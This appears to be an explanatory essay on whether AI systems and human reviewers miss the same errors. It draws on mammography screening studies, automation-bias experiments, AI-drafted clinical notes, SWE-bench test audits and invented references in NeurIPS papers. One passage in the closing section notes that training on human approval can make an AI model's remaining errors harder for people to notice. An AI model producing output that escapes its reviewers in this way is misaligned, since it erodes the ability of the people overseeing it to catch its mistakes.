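*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's AI system on past mammograms of 115,973 women from five British screening services. Of these women, 2,001 had cancer: 876 screen-detected, 336 interval and 789 next-round. First readers had flagged 43.7% of the cancers, and the AI system flagged 54.1%. The system flagged 25.0% of the interval cancers and 25.1% of the next-round ones. It also flagged 5.7% of the women without cancer, compared with 4.8% for first readers.

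The researchers then simulated double reading with the AI system in place of the second human, and counted a cancer as found if either reader flagged it. This pairing found 231 cancers that two humans had missed, but missed 40 that they had found.

These counts and the published detection rates give a rough estimate of how much the misses overlap. Of about 1,130 cancers that the first readers missed, the second human readers missed 89% and the AI system missed 73%. The AI system missed 46% of all cancers, and it would have missed the same share of these if its misses had been independent of the first readers'.

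The comparison somewhat favours the AI system, partly because the second reader could see the first reader's decision at four of the five services. The AI system also flagged some cancers by luck. At the two services where specialists had recorded the tumour's location, it marked the right place in only 58% of the interval cancers and 53% of the next-round cancers that it flagged. If similar shares apply to the 231 extra cancers, the system marked the tumour in roughly 130 of them.

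The simulation stopped before arbitration because nobody had responded to the AI system's flags at the time. Nearly all of the 231 must have been interval or next-round cancers, since a cancer counted as screen-detected only if a human had recalled the woman. The flags could have helped these women only if arbitrators had agreed to recall them, and in Warren and colleagues' companion study arbitrators dismissed three quarters of such cancers. The clinic would then have had to find the tumour, which it might not have done. In a Swiss study described below, 37 women had interval cancers that were visible in hindsight, and doctors had already done further tests on 15 of them without diagnosing cancer.

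A Dutch simulation had a similar result. In *AI as an independent second reader*, van Winkel, Peters and colleagues (2025) compared two human readers with a pair made up of one human and an AI system on 42,236 mammograms. The human-AI pair flagged 282 of the 291 cancers that double reading had found, plus 67 that emerged during four years of follow-up. Without arbitration, recalls would have risen from 1,244 to 2,112.

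### Cancers that neither finds

To measure shared blind spots, researchers need some other way of finding the cancers that both the human and the AI system missed. A hospital in Seoul had one, because its doctors often added ultrasound, and sometimes MRI, to the mammograms of women who had already been treated for breast cancer. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors*, studied 454 of these women who later developed cancer in the other breast:

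| | AI system found it | AI system missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist found it on the mammogram | 205 | 38 | 243 |
| Radiologist missed it on the mammogram | 66 | 145 | 211 |
| Total | 271 | 183 | 454 |

The AI system and the radiologist missed 145 of the same cancers, when about 85 would be expected if their misses were independent. The AI system caught 60% of all the cancers but only 31% of those the radiologist had missed. These women were not in a double-reading programme, and most had dense breasts, so the exact rates may not apply to ordinary screening.

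An AI system's errors can look almost independent of a human's when they are not, if a study doesn't count the cases that every reader missed. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, added an AI system to double reading for 15,356 German women. The average radiologist missed about 28 of the 115 cancers found, and the AI system caught 23 of those 28 (82%), close to the 89% it caught overall. But these figures leave out any cancers that both radiologists and the AI system missed.

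Many of the cancers that both AI and human readers miss were probably not visible on the mammogram. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) examined 119 interval cancers from a Swiss double-reading programme. Three radiologists re-read the mammograms, mixed with 90 normal ones, and judged that 37 of the cancers had been visible and 82 had not. The AI system gave a score of at least 50 out of 100 to 51% of the visible cancers, 13% of the others, and 13% of a reference group without cancer. At that threshold, it did no better than chance on the cancers that radiologists could not see even in hindsight.

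Moshina and colleagues reviewed 46 interval cancers. The AI system marked the right place in 5 of the 8 cancers that readers had clearly missed, 10 of the 19 with faint signs and 1 of the 19 with no sign that called for a recall. An older version of the system did better in a study of ordinary mammograms that they cite. Of 120 interval cancers with the highest risk score, it had correctly marked 37 that reviewers classed as showing nothing. An AI system may sometimes pick up signs that people do not recognise, but most of the evidence suggests that it mainly catches visible cancers that two people happened to overlook.

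AI systems also seem to miss those overlooked cancers more often than others. Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues (2024), in *AI for interpreting screening mammograms*, tested two older models on 729 cancers from Australian screening. Experts judged that 24.8% of these cancers had been visible at an earlier screen, when two readers had missed them. The better model caught 83.0% of the overlooked cancers and 89.5% of the rest. Among the overlooked cancers, it caught 86% of those where two experts' marks of the tumour's location matched almost perfectly and 79% of those where the marks matched poorly.

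Jiang and colleagues conclude that adding the model to double reading could find more than 82% of the cancers that two readers now overlook. That estimate is almost certainly too optimistic. The model also caught about 89% of the cancers that experts could not see at all on the earlier mammograms, so the researchers seem to have tested it on the later mammograms, where people had found the tumours. The results suggest that cancers people once overlooked remain somewhat harder for a model to detect later, but they are not evidence that the model would have caught them on the earlier mammograms.

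### Different strengths

An AI system can match a human reader's overall sensitivity while finding different cancers. In *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, Elhakim, Stougaard and colleagues (2023) set an AI system's threshold so that it found as many cancers as the first readers in southern Denmark, 1,301 of 2,041. The AI system flagged 139 interval cancers and 1,162 screen-detected cancers, while the first readers flagged 39 and 1,262. Part of this difference comes from the definitions, because a cancer counts as screen-detected only if people found it.

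The most consistent difference is in lobular cancers:

- In the German study, the AI system caught 13 of 14 purely lobular cancers, while the average radiologist caught 7.
- In Seoul, the AI system caught 16 of 23 and radiologists caught 9.
- In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the AI system missed 2 of 15, while at least one human first reader missed 6. (Several people read each case, so this comparison favours the AI system.)

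Each study included few lobular cancers, but the results were in the same direction. Human readers often miss the same lobular tumours, so a reader that detects them more easily is especially useful.

Human readers may be better at finding some fast-growing cancers. The German AI system missed 4 of 12 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, while the average radiologist missed 2. All nine invasive cancers that only the AI system found were a slower-growing type. Of the highest-grade cancers detected in Danish screening, first readers flagged 94% and the AI system flagged 74%. Kelly and colleagues report that 93% of the extra cancers in their simulation were "high risk", but they counted every invasive cancer as high risk, including slow-growing ones.

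The evidence on tumour size is contradictory. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* (van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues, 2025) examined 26 cancers on which an AI system and at least one radiologist had disagreed. The cancers that the AI system missed had a median size of 9 mm, compared with 21 mm for those that radiologists missed. But in the German study, which used another company's system, the AI system caught 36 of 39 invasive cancers up to 10 mm across, while the average radiologist caught 28. An organisation should not assume that different AI systems share the same blind spots.

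Some differences arise because human readers can use earlier mammograms and Google's system cannot. Among women at their first screen, who had no earlier images, the system recalled 7.1% and found slightly more cancers than the first readers, who recalled 11.8%. At later screens, the system recalled more women than the human readers did.

### The threshold determines how much AI adds

An AI system gives each examination a score and flags those above a chosen threshold. In Seoul, the median score was 81 out of 100 for cancers that the radiologist also found, but 33 for those that only the AI system found. If the threshold were raised to reduce false alarms, many of the cancers that only the AI system found would therefore be the first it missed.

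With a stricter threshold, the AI system in the Danish study lost 6% of the screen-detected cancers it had flagged but 22% of the interval cancers. In Aberdeen, by contrast, a stricter setting would have lost only 1 of the 11 extra cancers. An organisation that wants to raise the threshold should check which detections it would lose, since overall sensitivity can fall only slightly even when the system stops catching many of the errors that people miss.

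The right threshold can also change over time. Kelly and colleagues set thresholds using older data and then ran the system in the background at two London services in 2023 and 2024. The system initially flagged 11.3% and 12.3% of women for recall, while first readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. Newer X-ray machines were one likely cause.

### How a model can inherit its teachers' blind spots

Developers train an AI system on examples labelled "cancer" or "normal". The system can learn human mistakes from these labels, depending on where they come from:

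- **Readers' opinions.** If the label records what a radiologist decided, every cancer the radiologist missed carries the label "normal". Training then rewards the model for missing it too.
- **Biopsies.** A biopsy corrects false alarms, because a recalled woman who turns out not to have cancer gets the right label. It does not correct misses, because women whom the readers pass do not have biopsies.
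- **Later diagnoses.** Developers can use cancer registries to relabel an image if the woman is diagnosed within the next few years. The model then sees examples of what people overlooked. But some of these images show no trace of a tumour, and cancers that nobody has diagnosed yet still count as normal.

The effect could be strong. In the earlier example with invented numbers, two reviewers of kind A catch only about 4 of the 20 hard errors. If a developer used their decisions as labels, the other 16 or so would be labeled correct in the training data.

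A model could still learn to flag hard errors from the 4 correct labels if it can tell hard errors apart from sound items. If reviewers caught none of the hard errors, it would have no correct examples of them to learn from. A model is also unlikely to copy one reader's lapses in attention, because other readers will have caught similar cancers. This may be why an AI system trained on biopsy results can still find cancers that two people overlooked. A model is most likely to miss the cases that nearly everyone who labeled its training data also missed.

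Developers do not always disclose how they label their data. Lehnen and colleagues report that their system was trained on more than 200,000 mammograms, including over 10,000 biopsy-proven cancers and some cancers that readers had missed, but the details are proprietary. Jiang and colleagues trained their models further on cancers from the Australian programme, including overlooked ones. The better model's sensitivity for overlooked cancers rose from 68.5% to 82.8%, and the gap in sensitivity between these and other cancers narrowed. This could be because the model had seen more examples of such cancers, or because it had adapted to Australian equipment. Neither study trained the same model on different kinds of label, so they cannot show how much of a blind spot comes from the labels.

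The labels used in a test also affect how accurate an AI system appears. Google's system had a sensitivity of 91.3% when only screen-detected cancers counted, but 54.1% when interval and next-round cancers were included. In Denmark, the AI system was set to match the first readers' sensitivity, but it had higher sensitivity than they did when Elhakim and colleagues added cancers diagnosed at the next screen or later. A test that uses only the errors people have already found will therefore make an AI system look more accurate than it is, while hiding its advantage over people.

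### What the trials add

Trials in live screening show how many AI-only cancers remain after people have reviewed the flags. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study of 55,581 women, two radiologists and an AI system each judged the mammograms, and a human consensus meeting settled disagreements. The figures in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* allow a comparison of three teams:

| Readers | Cancers found per 1,000 women | Approximate number of cancers |
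|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4.50 | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 4.70 | 261 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 4.84 | 269 |

Adding the AI system to two radiologists increased the number of cancers found by about 19. Adding a second radiologist to one radiologist and the AI system increased it by about 8, so replacing the second radiologist with the AI system would miss some cancers even though it would find more in total.

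In the German study, adding the AI system to two radiologists raised the number of cancers found from 105 to 115. It also raised the number of cases sent to the consensus meeting from 1,403 to 2,264 and the number of women recalled from 689 to 838. Neither study's detection counts can show how many cancers everyone missed.

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial in Sweden did count cancers that surfaced later. It randomly assigned women to screening with AI support or to standard double reading. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results for 105,915 women:

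| | With AI support | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI support, but the difference could easily be due to chance (the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher). The trial still met its main goal of showing that AI support was no more than 20% worse than standard double reading.

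The rise in sensitivity is less likely to be due to chance, but it came mostly from finding more cancers at screening. The published rates imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI support and 262 without, a difference of 76, while the number of interval cancers differed by only about 11. Many of the other extra cancers would presumably have been found at the next screen or later, and some might never have caused harm.

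MASAI tested a whole workflow in which the AI system sorted the examinations and marked suspicious areas. The system scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the system's marks on examinations scored 8 or higher, and they had to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

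The better results could therefore have several causes. The AI system may have detected cancers that radiologists would have missed, or its marks may have changed how they read the images. Sorting may also have helped by itself, because cancer was much more common among the examinations with high scores, and radiologists miss fewer cancers when cancer is common. The trial cannot separate these effects or show how independent the AI system's misses were of the radiologists'. That would require recording each radiologist's decision before the AI system's output could influence it, as the German researchers did.

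## What happens when reviewers see the AI's answer first?

People who see an AI system's answer before judging for themselves are more likely to miss the errors that the system missed. The same answer influences every reviewer who sees it, so a second reviewer may catch few of the errors that the first one missed. People also make the opposite mistake of rejecting correct AI output.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or on the absence of an alarm, when one's own judgement would have been better. In *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) describe two forms: errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm, and errors of commission, where a person acts on a false alarm or a wrong suggestion.

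### Two models of a person working with a machine

*Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) models computer-aided detection (CAD), an older kind of software that marks areas of a mammogram for a reader to examine.

Their parallel model describes how CAD's designers intended people to use it. The reader searches the images alone, then looks at the marks and examines anything the search missed. The reader must still judge whether a detected area justifies a recall, so the process can fail in two ways:

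P(failure) = P(both miss the tumour) + P(at least one detects it, but the reader misjudges it)

In this model, the machine cannot make the reader's search worse. It helps less when it misses the same tumours as the reader, as in the covariance formula for two kinds of reviewer.

Strigini and colleagues doubted that readers really work this way. Searching and judging may not be separate steps, and nothing stops a reader from glancing at the marks first. Their sequential model drops these assumptions. The reader sees the machine's output along with the images, and only the reader's decision counts:

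P(Hf) = P(Hf|Ms)P(Ms) + P(Hf|Mf)P(Mf)

H is the human, M is the machine, f is failure and s is success. P(Hf|Mf), for example, is the probability that the reader misses a cancer that the machine also failed to mark. If *t* is the difference P(Hf|Mf) − P(Hf|Ms), the formula becomes:

P(Hf) = P(Hf|Ms) + P(Mf) × *t*

When *t* is 0, the reader does equally well whether the machine succeeds or fails, and when *t* is 1, the reader is right exactly when the machine is. Even with a perfect machine, readers would still fail at a rate of P(Hf|Ms), the probability that the reader fails when the machine succeeds, because they sometimes dismiss a correct mark.

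The size of *t* also determines where a better machine would help. In one of the paper's examples, with invented but realistic numbers, readers miss 18.9% of cancers. Nine in ten cancers are easy, and on these the reader does almost as well without a correct mark. If the machine missed a tenth as many of the easy cancers, readers would still miss 18.7% of all cancers. The same improvement on the difficult ones would reduce the readers' overall miss rate to 17.1%.

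A large *t* does not prove that the machine influenced anyone, because some cancers are hard for both the machine and the reader to detect, and the reader would have missed those anyway. To separate influence from difficulty, researchers need people to read the same cases without the machine.

### How a better machine can produce a worse team

Those calculations assume that readers behave the same way after the machine improves. Strigini and colleagues warn that they may become less attentive instead. Suppose a machine that misses 20% of errors gives way to one that misses 10%, and reviewers respond by searching less carefully wherever it has flagged nothing (the numbers are invented):

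| | Old machine | New machine, same attention | New machine, less attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors the machine misses | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Reviewer misses, among flagged errors | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Reviewer misses, among unflagged errors | 40% | 40% | 90% |
| One reviewer misses, overall | 16% | 13% | 18% |
| Two reviewers both miss, overall | 4.0% | 2.5% | 9.0% |

A reviewer who pays less attention misses 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 90%, or 18% of all errors. More errors get through than before, even though the machine misses half as many.

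The pair's results worsen much more than the single reviewer's. The share of errors that both reviewers miss more than doubles, from 4% to 9%, even though neither sees the other's decision. The calculation assumes that errors within each group, flagged and unflagged, are equally hard to catch. With the old machine, the second reviewer misses a quarter of the errors the first one missed; with the new machine and less attention, the second misses half. A single reviewer does worse than before only if they miss more than 70% of the unflagged errors, but for a pair the threshold is about 56%.

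Strigini and colleagues thought this might not happen in breast screening, where cancers are so rare that readers may never notice an improvement in the machine. Reviewers who see errors more often have more chances to adapt.

### Errors that the machine leaves unmarked

In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004), Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues gave 20 British readers 60 cases, 30 of them with cancer. They chose the cases so that CAD had failed to mark 20 of the 30 cancers. The readers already knew the tool from an earlier trial, in which it had missed far fewer. When the readers did surprisingly poorly, the researchers had 19 others judge the same cases without CAD.

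| What CAD had marked | Cancers recalled by readers with CAD | Cancers recalled by readers without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| The cancer | 81% | 90% |
| Only other places | 53% | 66% |
| Nothing | 21% | 46% |

Overall sensitivity was 52% with CAD and 68% without it. Six senior readers later judged that six of the cancers were probably invisible on the mammogram. Among the remaining cancers, readers recalled 33% of the unmarked ones with CAD and 54% without it.

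The researchers could not assign readers to the groups at random. The CAD group also did worse on the cancers that CAD had marked correctly and raised fewer false alarms, so its readers may have been less willing to recall patients in general. But the gap between the groups was 9 percentage points for the marked cancers and 25 for the unmarked ones, so that reluctance probably explains only part of the result.

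These figures show how two reviewers can both miss a cancer that the AI leaves unmarked. With CAD, the average reader missed 79% of the nine unmarked cancers, so two readers working separately would both miss at least 62% of them (0.79²), and more if some were harder to detect than others. Without CAD, the average reader missed 54%, so two readers could both miss at most 54%. The cancers that were probably invisible account for some of the difference. Among the other five, two readers would both miss at least 45% with CAD and at most 46% without it, so the two ranges just overlap.

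All 20 readers who used CAD missed two of the cancers it had not marked. Of the 19 readers without CAD, 6 recalled one of these cancers and 4 recalled the other. Combining the reviews of any number of the CAD readers would therefore not have caught either cancer. But the senior readers considered both almost undetectable, so some of the recalls may have been lucky.

In the earlier trial, 50 readers each judged 180 cases, 60 of them with cancer, once with CAD and once without. The trial found no significant average effect, but readers changed their recall decision in about 28% of cases. In *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (2013), Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues looked for a pattern in those changes. They graded each cancer by the share of readers who missed it without CAD, and each reader by how well they told cancers from normal cases.

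With CAD, the 44 less accurate readers' sensitivity for the 45 easier cancers rose by 1.6 percentage points, while the six most accurate readers' sensitivity for the 15 difficult cancers fell by 14.5 points. Those six had caught only about 40% of the difficult cancers without CAD, so they detected roughly a third fewer with it. CAD had correctly marked 37 of the 45 easier cancers but only 4 of the 15 difficult ones. It therefore helped least with the difficult cancers, where a second reader also adds least, and it hindered the readers most likely to catch them.

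This finding is based on six readers, and the researchers chose the dividing lines after seeing the data. People picked for doing well in one session tend to do slightly worse in another, although Povyakalo and colleagues thought this had little effect here.

Newer AI systems are much more accurate than the CAD of that period, but their misses can have a similar effect. In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from England's screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, judged 60 cases without AI and then, six weeks later, with it. For the 14 cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

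In the 14 cases where the system raised a false alarm, the share that readers correctly left unrecalled rose from 21% without the system to 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked something for recall without AI, but two did with the AI system's marks on screen. Those marks carried suspicion scores of 10% and 35%, which may have reassured the readers. Everyone read without AI first, so both changes could also come from a general reluctance to recall in the second session.

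Eye tracking showed that readers' eyes settled on fewer points per second when they looked at cancers the AI system had missed (0.44 instead of 0.47). This drop of about 6% seems too small to explain such a large loss of sensitivity. Some readers probably noticed the tumour but dismissed it because the system had not marked it. Alberdi and colleagues had suggested this explanation for CAD. They also suggested that readers who expect the machine to point out tumours may demand stronger evidence before recalling a woman whose images it has not marked.

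AI marks can also direct reviewers' attention usefully. *Mammography Study* (Hall, 2025) describes an experiment in which 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms. With AI, they looked longer at suspicious areas and distinguished cancers from normal cases slightly better on an overall measure, but neither sensitivity nor specificity changed significantly.

### Wrong opinions, and whether experience protects against them

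Some systems give an opinion on the whole case. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category on the standard BI-RADS scale. The researchers told them the suggestions came from an AI system, but had prepared the suggestions themselves. The first ten were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

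| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly after a correct suggestion | Rated correctly after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The table compares correct suggestions with wrong ones, and nobody rated the mammograms without seeing a suggestion. The gap therefore combines the help from correct advice with the harm from wrong advice.

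Two inexperienced radiologists who saw the same wrong suggestion would both give a wrong rating at least 64% of the time, and two very experienced ones would do so at least 30% of the time. If both radiologists in a pair adopted the suggested category, they would agree, so a process that arbitrates only disagreements would not review the case.

Other experiments also found that experience reduces the effect. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans for bulges in the arteries. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, the share that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%. Among very experienced readers, it stayed at 63%.

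*Stuck on Suggestions* (Aubreville, 2026) reports a smaller effect among 28 pathology experts who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. AI advice improved their performance overall, but they abandoned a correct first judgement after wrong advice at a rate of 7%. Experienced experts relied on the advice less. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

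Forming an opinion first does not fully prevent automation bias. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment led by Filippo Pesapane in which six radiologists read 200 mammograms. The researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI's suggestions by one BI-RADS category. When the radiologists saw an altered suggestion before deciding, they followed it 36.1% of the time. When they saw it afterwards, they still revised a correct opinion towards it in 33.9% of cases. The most experienced pair followed altered suggestions less often than the least experienced pair (30.0% against 41.7% when the suggestion came first).

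Both overall rates fell to about 17–18% when the radiologists saw heatmaps showing which parts of the image had influenced the AI system. But the radiologists always read with heatmaps last, after seeing the same mammograms twice, so familiarity may have helped. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane warns that such a map can also make a wrong assessment more convincing.

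Experience seems to protect more against wrong suggestions than against missing ones. An expert can check the place a false alarm marks and recognise harmless tissue, but has no such place to check when the machine marks nothing. This would explain why Taib's veteran readers and Povyakalo's most accurate ones both missed more cancers when they used the machine, although no experiment has directly compared the two kinds of error.

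### An AI system as the first reader

*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* tested what a second reader does after seeing the first reader's marks. The researchers used mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Five radiologists and an AI system served as first readers. Four other radiologists then each read every case and could accept the first reader's marks, dismiss them or add their own. This gave 1,760 paired readings, with each breast counted separately.

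The first reader was the AI system in a randomly chosen half of the cases and a radiologist in the other half. The second reader was randomly either told or not told which had read the case first. All marks looked the same, so the second reader could not identify their source from appearance alone.

| First reader's result | Readings | Second reader was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a cancer | 52 | 32 (62%) |
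| Found a cancer | 316 | 13 (4%) |
| Raised a false alarm | 394 | 201 (51%) |
| Correctly marked nothing | 998 | 55 (6%) |

For cancers, *t* in the sequential model is therefore about 0.57. The second readers always saw a first opinion, so these figures cannot separate the influence of that opinion from the effect of some cancers being hard for everyone.

The second readers made 213 corrections, and 193 of them removed a false alarm. This affected what they added to each kind of first reader:

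| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system alone | 83.6% | 71.5% | 74.0% |
| Radiologists alone, average | 84.3% | 84.5% | 84.5% |
| AI system, then a second reader | 85.2% | 79.5% | 80.8% |
| Radiologist, then a second reader | 90.7% | 83.6% | 85.0% |

The second reader raised sensitivity by about six percentage points when the first reader was a radiologist, but by less than two points when it was the AI system. After the AI system, the second reader mostly removed false alarms. Second readers dismissed 13 correctly marked cancers, all of which the AI system had marked. If they had kept those 13, sensitivity with the AI system reading first would have been about 92%, slightly higher than with two radiologists.

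Most of the dismissed tumours were small or faint. The researchers also suggest that some boxes were the wrong size to draw attention to the tumour, and that the many false alarms may have tired the readers. Distrust of AI does not easily explain the dismissals, because in six of the 13, the second reader did not know the source of the mark.

Second readers corrected the AI system's errors more readily than those of human first readers. After accounting for whether the first reading was correct, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the AI system read first. Second readers may have checked the AI system's readings more closely, or its errors may have been easier to recognise. They removed 63% of the AI system's false alarms on large calcium deposits, which are usually harmless, but only 21% of those on benign masses.

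The random disclosure is better evidence of scrutiny. When second readers knew that the first reader was the AI system, they made corrections in 19.1% of readings, compared with 13.6% when they did not know. (These appear to be shares of all the readings. Of the readings that contained a first reader's error, second readers corrected 48%.)

The setting differed from ordinary screening in ways that probably encouraged scrutiny. Cancer was common, there were no earlier mammograms for comparison, and the second readers had received a summary of the AI system's accuracy and typical mistakes. One author worked for the system's maker.

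### What decides between too much trust and too little

The same reader can trust an AI system too much when it marks nothing and too little when it marks something. This is partly reasonable if the system flags a great deal. The CAD tool in Alberdi and colleagues' experiment reportedly caught around 90% of cancers, but in the original trial it marked something in about 60–75% of normal cases. If 12 in 1,000 women have cancer and the tool marks 70% of those without it, a mark raises a woman's risk only from 1.2% to about 1.5%, while the absence of a mark lowers it to about 0.4%.

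Readers who learn this will dismiss most marks and relax when there are none. They will usually be right, but they will tend to miss the cancers that the machine missed, along with faint ones that it correctly marked. Two readers with the same experience of the tool will have learned the same lesson, and so share the resulting blind spot. This fits the Strasbourg dismissals and the London arbitrators' rejection of most AI flags. Radiologists in the ScreenTrustCAD trial also relied less on flags from AI than on flags from a colleague, according to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*

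People follow wrong suggestions more readily when the system has seemed reliable, as it did in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, where its first ten answers were correct. To reject a wrong suggestion, they also need some way to recognise the mistake. The Strasbourg readers could often see that a calcium deposit was harmless, but they had less reason to overrule the mark when it was on a benign mass.

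Only some of these explanations come from controlled comparisons. The Strasbourg researchers randomly varied whether readers were told that a mark came from the AI system, but nobody has separately varied the number of false alarms, the system's apparent track record and how easy its output is to check. Disclosure also has a limited effect on the errors that matter most here. It increased corrections overall, but mainly of false alarms, and readers who knew that the mark was the AI system's accounted for seven of the 13 dismissed cancers.

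## Does the pattern hold when people review AI-written text and code?

Several people can miss the same error in text or code, much as radiologists miss the same tumour. But when invented references appeared in papers at a leading AI conference, most of the reviewers had probably never checked the references. Unlike X-rays, AI text often comes from models trained on human approval, and this training can make the remaining errors harder for people to notice.

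### Several people, one AI draft

A direct test of redundant review would give several people the same AI output to review separately, then count the errors they all missed. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* comes close. Six physicians wrote discharge notes for emergency patients with and without AI drafts. The researchers audited 50 of the drafts and found one invented entry and six omissions.

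The invented entry recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it, and the least experienced one left it in. Any two of them working together would have caught it, but a single error is weak evidence of how often pairs would catch such errors.

The omissions are more worrying. The researchers checked the notes that physicians had written without AI for the same six cases, and 21 of those 36 notes (58%) left out the same item as the AI draft. They took this as a sign that the items were not very important. That may be right, but a blind spot shared by the physicians and the AI system would produce the same result. If two of the six physicians were picked at random, both would have left out the item in 30% to 53% of cases, depending on how the 21 omissions were spread across the cases. Leaving something out of one's own note is different from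 overlooking a gap in a draft, so these figures are only a rough guide to what two reviewers would miss.

*For the record*, a review of research on automatically drafted clinical notes, suggests that omissions may be especially hard to catch because the reviewer has to recognise what is absent. Human review still helped greatly in one study it cites, cutting clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. But a second person who reads only the draft has the same difficulty with omissions as the first, since nothing in the draft shows what is missing.

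In software, the closest equivalent of an interval cancer is a bug that people find only after merging a change into the main code. Such bugs seem to be harder for other reviewers to catch too. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), an AI reviewer caught 79.6% of the bugs that people had found before merging, but 64.2% of those found only afterwards.

### Three annotators for every coding task

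SWE-bench is a set of programming tasks based on real problem reports from 12 open-source Python projects. An AI system receives a report and the project's code, writes a fix, and passes if the fix satisfies tests it cannot see. The review of these tests is a useful example of redundant review because the reviewers had clear instructions and a later audit looked for what they had missed. However, it is not a review of AI output, since people wrote the tests.

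Some of the original tests were unfair because they rejected fixes that worked. OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 of the tasks (*Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). Three developers separately rated each task on how vague its description was and whether its tests would reject valid solutions. If even one reported a severe problem, OpenAI dropped the task. This removed 68.3% of the tasks, and OpenAI chose 500 of the remainder for a new version called SWE-bench Verified.

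The research group Epoch AI later estimated that only 5–10% of the tasks in the new version were flawed. It based this partly on three people having checked each task, but the estimate was too low. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and another team rechecked any problem they raised.

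| Main flaw | Share of the 138 tasks |
|---|---|
| Tests required a particular way of writing the fix | 35.5% |
| Tests checked for features that the description did not mention | 18.8% |
| Other serious problems | 5.1% |
| Any of these | 59.4% |

That is about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the benchmark even if the other 362 are sound. In one of them, the tests call a function named "get_annotation", which the task description never mentions. A programmer who solved the problem but chose another name would fail. In another, the tests cover three problems, but the description covers only one.

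None of the three annotators can have reported a severe problem with any of these tasks, although OpenAI had asked them about this kind of flaw. It is less clear whether they shared a blind spot. If all of the roughly 1,160 tasks that the screening removed were flawed, at least 7% of the flawed tasks got past all three annotators. Independent misses would produce a similar result if each annotator missed 40% of the flaws (0.4³ is about 6%). The number of joint misses alone therefore cannot show whether the annotators' errors were correlated. Researchers would also need to know how often each annotator missed a flaw that another one caught.

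The type of flaw suggests that the reviewers shared a difficulty. To see that a test is too strict, a reviewer has to imagine a correct solution that the test would reject. Someone who reads the test alongside the description can easily accept the solution the test expects as the natural one, and a second or third person may do the same. OpenAI also did not require the annotators to be experts in the projects, although it gave them time to study the code.

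The engineers in the audit had an advantage because OpenAI had selected tasks that a capable model kept failing. Radiologists likewise judged that more cancers had been missed when they knew they were reviewing interval cancers. So some of the 82 tasks may reflect a stricter standard in 2026 rather than an oversight in 2024.

Selecting tasks that a model fails also gives a one-sided picture, because it exposes tests that reject correct fixes but not tests that accept wrong ones. OpenAI looked for both in a later audit of SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmark it had recommended as a replacement. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks, and five engineers reviewed each one, forming a judgement before they saw the AI analysis. The engineers identified 249 flawed tasks, while AI agents, with a researcher making the final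 decision, identified 200. The engineers reported overly lenient tests in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. The engineers did not review the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the true number of flawed tasks could be higher.

### Invented references at NeurIPS

In January 2026 GPTZero reported that it had scanned 4,841 papers accepted for the 2025 Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), a leading venue for AI research, and confirmed 100 invented references in just over 50 of them. At least three reviewers had read each paper. GPTZero sells detection software, and another AI conference has hired it to check submissions, according to Goldman (2026), in *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*.

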